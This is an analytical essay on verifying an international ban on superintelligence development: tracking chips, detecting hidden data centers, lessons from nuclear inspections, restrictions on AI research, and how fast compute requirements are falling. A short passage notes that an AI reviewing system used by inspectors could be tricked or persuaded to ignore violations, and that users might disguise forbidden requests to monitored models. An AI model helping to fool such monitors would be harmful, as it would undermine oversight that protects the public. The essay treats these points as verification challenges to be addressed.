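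Tracking new chips also limits how long inspectors must search for old ones. If no new chip can leave the tracking system, a secret project has only the chips it hid before the agreement began. It can't replace those that fail, and it falls further behind the technology at monitored sites. Inspectors would still have to find the chips already hidden.

### Finding the chips that nobody declared

Epoch AI has tried to locate the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of its data, there are about 20.2 million frontier chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but the facilities in its catalog hold only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. Its small team used permits, company documents and commercial satellite images, and looked only for the largest sites. A government could learn much more, since it can order companies to say where their chips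 are.

The other 4.5 million chips are the more serious problem. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China without naming the companies, and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Presumably most of that million belong to ordinary businesses with nothing to hide. But even if inspectors eventually accounted for 99.9 percent of the 20.2 million chips, which would be very hard, about 20,000 would still be missing. If those were all H100s in one place, they could break MIRI's limit in a day and a half.

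When records don't reveal a data center, inspectors have to look for the building, which they can recognize mainly by its cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) of power and has to remove the same amount of heat, which usually takes rows of cooling towers or large chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square meters, and buildings that small rarely have so much cooling. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

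The 10 MW threshold below which satellite detection may fail is uncertain. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies have better images and more experience. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number shows what public research can do but doesn't establish the smallest facility that anybody could find.

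Even so, the figure helps compare what inspectors can see with what a ban forbids. Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A site barely large enough for satellites to detect could therefore perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than a hundred times MIRI's limit, which it would pass in three days. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes and for the much higher limit of 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and others.

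| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

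Inspectors could not enforce the 10²⁴ limit by searching for suspicious buildings, because a container full of chips could break it within a year. A limit of 10²⁷ would be far easier to enforce, since only a very large site could reach it quickly. But it would also let developers train models hundreds of times larger than MIRI's drafters consider safe, which leaves less room for error about where danger begins.

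MIRI's limit has a wide safety margin, so a project could break it without building a superintelligence, and inspectors who missed a small violation might still catch the project before it became catastrophic. Suppose inspectors have a 30 percent chance each year (a number invented for this example) of finding a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. If a dangerous system needed 10²⁷ operations, training would take eight years, and inspectors would have about a 94 percent chance of finding the site in time. If 10²⁵ operations were enough, training would take a month, and the chance would be about 3 percent. Nobody knows which number of operations is closer to the truth, and better training methods keep reducing the number needed.

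Electricity records could narrow the search. A data center uses a lot of power at a steady rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, so inspectors could use a high, steady load only to decide where to look. A 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The study acknowledged that it had probably missed some, and companies have built many more since. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW, but they could not monitor tens of thousands of smaller ones, let alone the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity as a container of chips.

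All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government did, inspectors could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart are just as skeptical about searching for buildings, because they calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They advise governments to track chips and use the search for secret data centers as a supplement.

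Spreading training over many small sites makes it even harder to detect, because inspectors could overlook each site or mistake it for something harmless. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) responds by adding a memory limit to the 16-chip rule in MIRI's draft. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to be registered even if its chips were slow. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and force a violator to use five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and MIRI announced the estimate before publishing the full study.

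Doubling the cost would not stop a government with billions to spend, and Scher and Thiergart recommend that verification make violations at least a hundred times harder. The extra sites matter more, because each one needs chips and people. MIRI expects that a violator would need tens of thousands of sites, plus technicians to visit them all, any of whom might talk. The violator would also have to collect the chips before the inspectors' first inventory. The United States and China could also demand challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that one of them suspects, and evidence from one site could lead inspectors to the others.

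Private companies that rent their computing would find it harder to hide a training run by splitting it up. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) studied developers who divide or alter their work to stay under a regulatory threshold. Using realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe, they conclude that detecting this is probably practical. Their method would help a government police its own industry, but it would do little to reveal a secret government project that ran on its own machines.

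### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same division between declared and hidden sites for half a century. Mauricio Baker, who also led the RAND paper, reviews their record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The paper covers agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet limits on missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests. In each category, the strongest verification system that governments widely adopted has had no known major failure.

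Inspections have the best record at declared facilities. Members of the NPT without nuclear weapons have to report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. No state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under these comprehensive safeguards. This is encouraging for the monitored sites in a superintelligence ban, but uranium is easier to account for than computation, because it is still there to measure at a later inspection, while a chip's past computations are not.

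The record on secret facilities is much worse. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons at hidden sites while under the IAEA's older agreements, and the inspectors did not notice. In Iraq, scientists worked on the bomb in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. The world learned how close they had come only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Baker explains that the negotiators of those agreements did not design them to find secret facilities. Some assumed that national intelligence agencies would find them, and others thought that no government would accept inspections intrusive enough to do so.

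After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA developed Additional Protocols, agreements that let its inspectors investigate suspicious locations across a country. They have had no known major failure, but few states have tested them. The main test has been in Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found traces of processed uranium that the government could not convincingly explain. The IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look, and it can take years to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had both types of agreement.

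Baker's lesson for AI is hopeful, provided that governments develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and start with a limited system that they can strengthen later. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. Rival powers have also accepted permanent inspectors at secret military sites. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections in the arms talks of the early 1970s because it feared espionage, but by 1987 it had agreed to them in a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, thirty American inspectors then lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

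But the advocates of a ban do not have much time to let a weak inspection system fail and improve. The IAEA could learn from its failure in Iraq because Iraq had not yet built a bomb. The advocates think that if a superintelligence ban failed completely even once, there might be no chance to fix it. MIRI's draft would require intrusive inspections from the start, whereas Soviet and American officials first got used to them through looser agreements.

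The scale of inspection is less of an obstacle, at least for large data centers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, a number of sites close to the upper estimate for data centers above 10 MW in 2023. Staffing could be harder, because international inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, whereas a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. AI inspectors would also have to make judgments that chemical-weapons inspectors can avoid, since the same cluster of chips can train medical models or cyberweapons, while a nerve agent such as sarin has no civilian use.

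MIRI's challenge inspections may go unused, because governments have tended not to request such inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Under MIRI's draft, the great powers would be among the suspects, so an automatic trigger would be more useful but harder to persuade them to accept.

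### How much certainty is enough?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Their instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no seismologist had worked out either number. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

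Opponents of the nuclear test ban correctly argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. Supporters emphasized how difficult this would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. The evidence limited what either side could reasonably claim, but it couldn't settle how much risk to accept. Daley expects the same dispute over computing limits, with opponents treating each imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

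Inspectors might miss some violations of a ban, as they might under any arms-control agreement. The IAEA plans its checks at declared sites to give a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material. The ban's advocates believe a single violation would be very dangerous, so they cannot dismiss the demand for a higher standard as mere politics. If they reply that an imperfect ban is still better than none, they need to show that inspectors would catch most serious projects. The evidence for this is good for declared sites but poor for small hidden ones.

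More inspection can also make an agreement harder to reach. An inspector who learns enough to confirm that a data center is following the rules may also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites serve its military. A government that fears this restricts access, which makes its rival more doubtful and leads it to ask for more. Daley argues that AI could make both problems worse, because better analysis helps inspectors detect cheating but also infer secrets from harmless-looking data. He recommends letting the inspected country see exactly what inspectors collected and kept, though he admits that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state.

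Daley discusses an agreement to declare large training runs while development continues. A complete halt might ease the secrecy problem, since the two countries would have fewer new training methods to protect from each other. Some of the problem would remain, because their existing models would still be valuable and some data centers would still do intelligence work.

Inspectors would also have to find forbidden runs quickly. Daley observes that if they discover a run only after someone has finished and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. A site with 10,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit between weekly inspections, so declared sites would need continuous monitoring. How quickly inspectors would have to find hidden sites depends on how long a project would have to run beyond the limit before it became dangerous.

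Governments could settle some of the technical questions before they negotiate. A group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests. That treaty has never entered into force, but its sensors detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Daley suggests a much faster version for AI, with short rounds of testing that could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists would test what each monitoring system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. These trials would replace some of today's guesses with measured detection rates. Each government would still have to decide whether those rates were good enough, given that without an agreement it would have no inspectors in its rival's data centers.

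## Could a ban on AI research be policed?

AI could continue to improve even if inspectors found every large data center, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more from the computing that a ban allowed. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they included research restrictions in MIRI's draft because they think a halt could not last without them.

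They worry partly about gradual progress in algorithms. One estimate they cite suggests that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters and eventually people's own computers. Progress can also come in jumps that give inspectors little warning. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven when Google researchers introduced it in 2017. Somebody might also find an approach to AI that needs little computing, which would make counting chips nearly useless.

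The draft would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose systems, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. An international body would decide which restricted work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring, and governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Restricted research would be hard to separate from research on applications, since a cheaper way to train a medical model may work just as well on a general one.

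### How little equipment a discovery takes

Enriching uranium requires uranium and specialized machinery, but a researcher can test an idea for a better training method with a computer and some chips. Critics conclude that governments could police such ideas only by watching what researchers read, write and run.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how many chips this kind of research takes. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, two leading open-weight models (anyone can download their trained parameters). For each innovation, he estimated how many operations the experiments in the original paper had used and recorded the speed of the hardware. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than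 eight H100s.

Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations. Many of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. The transformer needed more, but the eight chips its inventors used were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat every experiment in their paper in about 28 hours.

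Even under MIRI's 16-chip rule, a lot of important research would remain within reach of anyone with half a million dollars. About half of the innovations took no more than roughly 10²¹ operations, which 16 H100s could perform in two days, and a training run that small would not need approval. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

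Barnett's figures understate how much computing developers actually used, because they leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. They also exclude all post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. New innovations have been taking more computing to develop. If the trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would involve about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide than eight. But researchers who have plenty of chips have little reason to economize. Barnett thinks strict limits could push them toward methods that need less computing to discover and use, the kind that would most undermine a ban.

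### Discovering a method and using it

The advocates reply that a small laboratory may not be able to tell which of its discoveries matter. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data. The rule was wrong, partly because they had derived it from small models, and DeepMind researchers corrected it two years later.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that some of the most valuable methods also become more valuable at larger scale. They trained very small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the older type of language model that transformers replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the largest computing budgets of 2023, two changes,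 the transformer and the corrected budget rule, accounted for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other improvements they tested helped about equally at every size, but together gave less than a tenfold gain.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest model tested had 29 million parameters and frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Even if it is right, it is better evidence that a secret laboratory could not fully exploit a discovery than that it could not make one. An eightfold advantage on tiny models is easy to notice. A secret team that had invented the transformer would have known it was valuable, but would have needed a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors would have had a better chance of finding the cluster.

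The advocates also argue that few people can advance the frontier of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a frontier model. Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge.

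Governments could keep track of several thousand specialists and pay some of them to do other work. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists in this way, so that they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb. But tracking known specialists would not help against someone governments had not identified. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a completely different approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

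### What making it illegal would achieve

A ban would affect many people who were never inspected, because a company could not openly raise billions of dollars to commit a crime, and a university could not build a department around one. *Why a research ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, offers a guess that outlawing the publication of new AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations. It also acknowledges that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form underground networks.

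Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, is more cautious, expecting total effort on frontier research to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its level before the agreement. He calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. If 5,000 researchers had been doing this work, the remaining effort would equal that of 50 to 500. That number could exceed Luan's count of the people who matter most, though those who broke the law would probably be less skilled on average and have far fewer chips.

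Progress might also slow by less than effort does, because researchers at competing companies often duplicate one another's work. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of effort. Cutting effort to 10 percent would then leave progress at about 32 percent of its old pace, and cutting it to 1 percent would leave it at 10 percent. The smaller cut would turn a decade of progress into about three decades, which is useful but may not be enough for a halt meant to last that long. The larger cut would gain a lot of time.

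The history of encryption suggests that a ban on AI research would be hard to enforce. For years, American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. The discussion of tsvibt's post on AGI bans includes this example, with the comment that the rules made exports illegal without preventing them. But encryption was useful, and many programmers thought the restrictions were foolish. A research ban would work better if most researchers believed that breaking it might kill everyone, and the advocates are counting on that.

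### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher sorts his 28 mechanisms for checking compliance into four groups. Five of the mechanisms would help prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower programs, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small projects leave few clues |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software, review before publication | Inspectors must know the organization exists |
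| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, scanning the requests that users send to models | Undeclared chips escape |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Protecting secret algorithms, preventing the development or release of models that can do AI research | Ideas leak and copies are hard to recall |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective at exposing covert projects. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to informants and their families, which matters most to people whose government punishes disclosure. Many insiders may be worried. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, report that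 more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on tools for governing AI. But signing a letter is much safer than exposing a state secret, and a project with ten carefully chosen members might have nobody willing to talk.

Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, intercept communications and recruit informants. They could also read what researchers publish, since some violators would believe in their cause and want to share their results. But Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programs, because its only conspicuous equipment is chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few of them.

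For known companies, he prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment records and report to inspectors only whether it had found restricted research, without showing them the company's secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the company had submitted all its code, and that nobody could trick the reviewing system or persuade it to ignore a violation. They could combine these checks with auditors who work at the company full time, as federal inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

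Another promising check is for inspectors to review the code for training runs at monitored data centers and reject any new method relevant to frontier AI. If a secret team with 16 chips discovered a better way to train language models and tried to use it on a large monitored cluster, the inspectors would see the new method, which would be evidence of forbidden research and a reason to stop the run. Gundlach and colleagues' results make this check more valuable, because the methods that gain most from scale are the ones a violator would most want to use on a large cluster. The check would not catch a government that had its own secret data center.

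Keeping existing knowledge secret could also delay a violator. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recalls that in 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld findings that showed graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which they could not get enough of. But the physicists began protecting their secret when it was new, whereas thousands of people already know how to train a large language model.

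Together, the mechanisms work best against an established company, which has many employees, valuable assets and a known address. They work less well against a few ideologically motivated academics, though Scher expects such people to make slow progress unless they find a completely new approach. They are weakest against a government that protects its own secret project. Scher calls hidden data centers the hardest part of the problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify research restrictions. Some methods, such as interviews and whistleblower programs, would be ready almost immediately, but others need years of engineering.

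### When AI systems do the research

The argument so far depends on people doing most of the research, which is becoming less true. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company based these figures on ratings by its own models. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and neither shows that an AI system could run a secret laboratory alone.

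Automating AI research would still weaken the enforcement methods that rely on people. A government that wanted a thousand researchers could run a thousand copies of a model, without recruiting anyone or worrying that a disillusioned employee would defect. Scher notes that a covert project currently needs both human experts and chips, but after sufficient automation it would need only chips.

Automated research would be easier to police than human research in some ways. An AI system does all its thinking on chips, so inspectors at a monitored site could scan every request and answer for forbidden work, while a human researcher can work out ideas unobserved. Scanning a machine's work also raises fewer moral and legal objections than scanning a person's. But users may disguise their requests, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a violator could move the work to an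 unmonitored cluster.

Existing models are therefore a bigger problem than they were when MIRI published its draft. Scher and colleagues wrote that models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to substantially advance superintelligence, which made it safer to let people keep using them. The companies' 2026 figures weaken that assumption. If current models can contribute to forbidden research, inspectors have to check how people use them as well as whether anyone is training new ones. *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper from June 2026, warns that such changes could eventually leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

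In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in computing or human labor. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 percent, although it appears to be rising. If they are right, a secret project with a fixed supply of chips probably could not start a runaway acceleration today. It could still defeat a ban, however, since even slow progress could produce a dangerous system if nobody stopped it.

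### How much power would governments gain?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. He fears that enforcing one for a long time would require a global police state. (He is not the Barnett who studied the 36 innovations.) Scher's catalog includes measures that might worry people, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, secured workplaces without personal phones, lie detectors and international search warrants. Scher warns that governments could use some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

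American courts might reject the part of the plan that classifies AI research. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat it as a prior restraint, which means the government stops speech before it happens. The Constitution nearly always forbids this unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A single paper that makes training 20 percent cheaper would hardly meet that test, even if fifty such papers would make the ban unenforceable. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent because it makes nuclear weapons designs secret by default, even when a private citizen works one out. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

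The advocates reply that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that stopping AI research would add little to that power and points out that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The proposed ban would apply to governments too. Scher and colleagues add that superintelligence would be a far greater threat to freedom than the ban. If it obeyed its makers, they say, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" could control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight.

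This comparison assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which most advocates doubt. They would answer that an uncontrollable one is no better. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, says that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would strip all states of their sovereignty". Either way, people would lose more freedom than they would under inspections, if someone would otherwise build superintelligence soon. If it is many decades away, or if strict licensing would prevent the same disaster, the surveillance would achieve much less. Researchers would also lose some privacy and freedom to publish as soon as the ban took effect, while the benefit to them would be a reduction in a risk that nobody can measure well.

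For most people, the intrusion would be small at first, because the 16-chip limit would not cover ordinary computers and few people work on frontier AI. But if secret research greatly reduced the computing power needed for training, governments would have to search smaller and smaller clusters or accept that the ban was failing. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumers' computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked. But their draft lets officials lower the limit when they think it necessary, so protection from such searches would depend partly on how well the research ban held.

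## Would falling computing requirements make any ban temporary?

Suppose that building a dangerous system today would take 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 80,000 H100s running for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed. If researchers then made training a thousand times more efficient, 80 chips could do it in the same time. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a facility with 80,000 chips but almost no chance of finding one with 80, which would fit in a shipping container. Critics conclude that even a ban that worked perfectly at first would be sure to fail later.

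Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the facility size below which an enforcement measure stops working. The search for secret data centers reaches that point at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to conceal the site. Checks on declared chips and on new ones from the factory outlast this search because inspectors deal with each chip individually, though the cost rises as more people become able to commit a violation. A government might eventually build a secret factory for simpler chips, but it would be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

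Defining superintelligence by its capabilities doesn't solve this, because the government would still have to find the system.

### Better methods and cheaper chips

Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations that a given capability requires. Cheaper hardware doesn't change that number, but it lets people perform the operations with less money and equipment. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. By its comparison, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100, launched in 2016, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

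If algorithms become three times more efficient each year and hardware improves by 49 percent a year, the gains multiply, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. A project that costs $1 billion today would then cost $1 million in 4.6 years, or in 6.3 years with algorithmic progress alone.

A ban could do much more about hardware than about algorithms. Every new chip is made in a factory, so a secret project couldn't easily buy the better ones. MIRI's draft also counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip uses up more of the unmonitored allowance. The weak point is consumer hardware, such as gaming graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this hardware out of their analysis. If dangerous training became practical on it, tracking AI chips would no longer be enough.

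Scher and colleagues considered a harsher option, scrapping the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them. A country that broke the agreement might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They chose the milder version so people could keep using today's models.

### How fast the requirement is falling

The usual estimate, the threefold annual fall that Scher and colleagues cite, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected more than 200 evaluations, from between 2012 and 2023, of how well language models predicted ordinary text. They fitted an equation relating the results to model size, training data and date, and found that the computing needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They counted only the computing used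 in pre-training.

Even this figure is less certain than its frequent use suggests. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers behind the 2024 paper acknowledges that their equation treated every laboratory's methods as equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this could have made the result much too high or much too low. When the researchers later recalculated the interval with more data, it ran from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

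Ho and others tried a different approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They combined many tests into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to the training computation, *F*, with the equation

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much a model gains from more computation, and *b* represents the quality of its methods and data. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, while *k* averaged 0.168. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six. But the estimate of *k* comes from only 12 models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. Depending on the generation, the factor is about 4, 5 or 20. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress.

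MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the well-known estimates. It measures how quickly others can match an existing model with less training computation. For each capability level, the author found the models that had reached it with the least computation so far, then drew a line through them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgment. As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, was more capable and took about a tenth of the computation to train.

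The lines imply rates from about 2 times a year at one capability level to 30,000 at another. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable. He said that developers may train newer models with the benchmarks in mind, and that reasoning models partly make up for smaller training runs by using more computing during inference. But he agreed that three times a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress. When the two compared forecasts of the computing needed to match one particular model a year later, the critic's implied a 13-fold fall and the author's a 20-fold fall. The author's overall estimate is also 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

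Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for frontier models. Cheaper chips and competition between companies account for part of that fall, so it suggests slower algorithmic progress than MIRI's estimate does. But they measured the price of running models, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

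The table applies these rates to the system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. The last two columns show when each of two clusters could first finish that training within a year. One is the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, and the other is the largest cluster that MIRI's draft lets people keep unmonitored. Both columns assume H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Requirement divided each year by | Source of the rate | Time until it falls to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until 10,000 H100s are enough | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
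|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 6.3 years | 1.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.9 years | 1.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 16 | MIRI, lower figure | 2.5 years | 9 months | 3.1 years |
| 60 | MIRI, higher figure | 1.7 years | 6 months | 2.1 years |

If these rates continued under a ban, the critics would be right about any halt meant to last decades. Even at the slowest rate, it would take less than two years before a project could move into facilities that satellites may miss. A government that hid its site well might not have to wait, since inspectors could miss 100,000 chips, which would already be enough. However, the 10²⁷ starting point is a guess. For each factor of ten that the true requirement is above or below it, the wait would be longer or shorter by 2.1 years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest.

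Lowering the limits wouldn't help for long. To keep pace with computing requirements that fall threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100 chips would have to drop to one in two and a half years.

The catch-up rates probably exaggerate the danger from a ban's violators. A company that is catching up knows its goal is possible, and it can often learn from the leader's methods or train a model on the leader's output. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a secret project would have no example to copy. The slower rates are a better guide to how soon somebody could build the first one. The catch-up rates would matter if a dangerous model already existed when the ban began, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop development well before one exists.

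### Would a ban slow the fall?

The advocates reply that these rates come from a period when companies were hiring thousands of researchers and buying chips as fast as factories could make them, and that outlawing this effort should slow progress.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their research on the origins of algorithmic progress that regulatory limits on computation may substantially slow that progress. With tiny amounts of computation, the innovations they studied and others they took from the literature together made training less than 100 times more efficient. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues think much of the difference arose because developers increased their computing budgets about fourfold each year, which magnified the gains from methods such as the transformer.

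The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the starting point. A series of ever larger modern transformers seems to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with the older LSTM, but stays twice as efficient when compared with an ordinary transformer. A violator starting today already has the transformer, so reducing the computing requirement further would take new methods. The violator might overlook some of these without a large cluster to test them on.

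In the Epoch AI post on software progress, the author takes this evidence seriously but doubts that it is conclusive, partly because it requires a long extrapolation from tiny models. The author also notes that frontier models had recently improved a great deal without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

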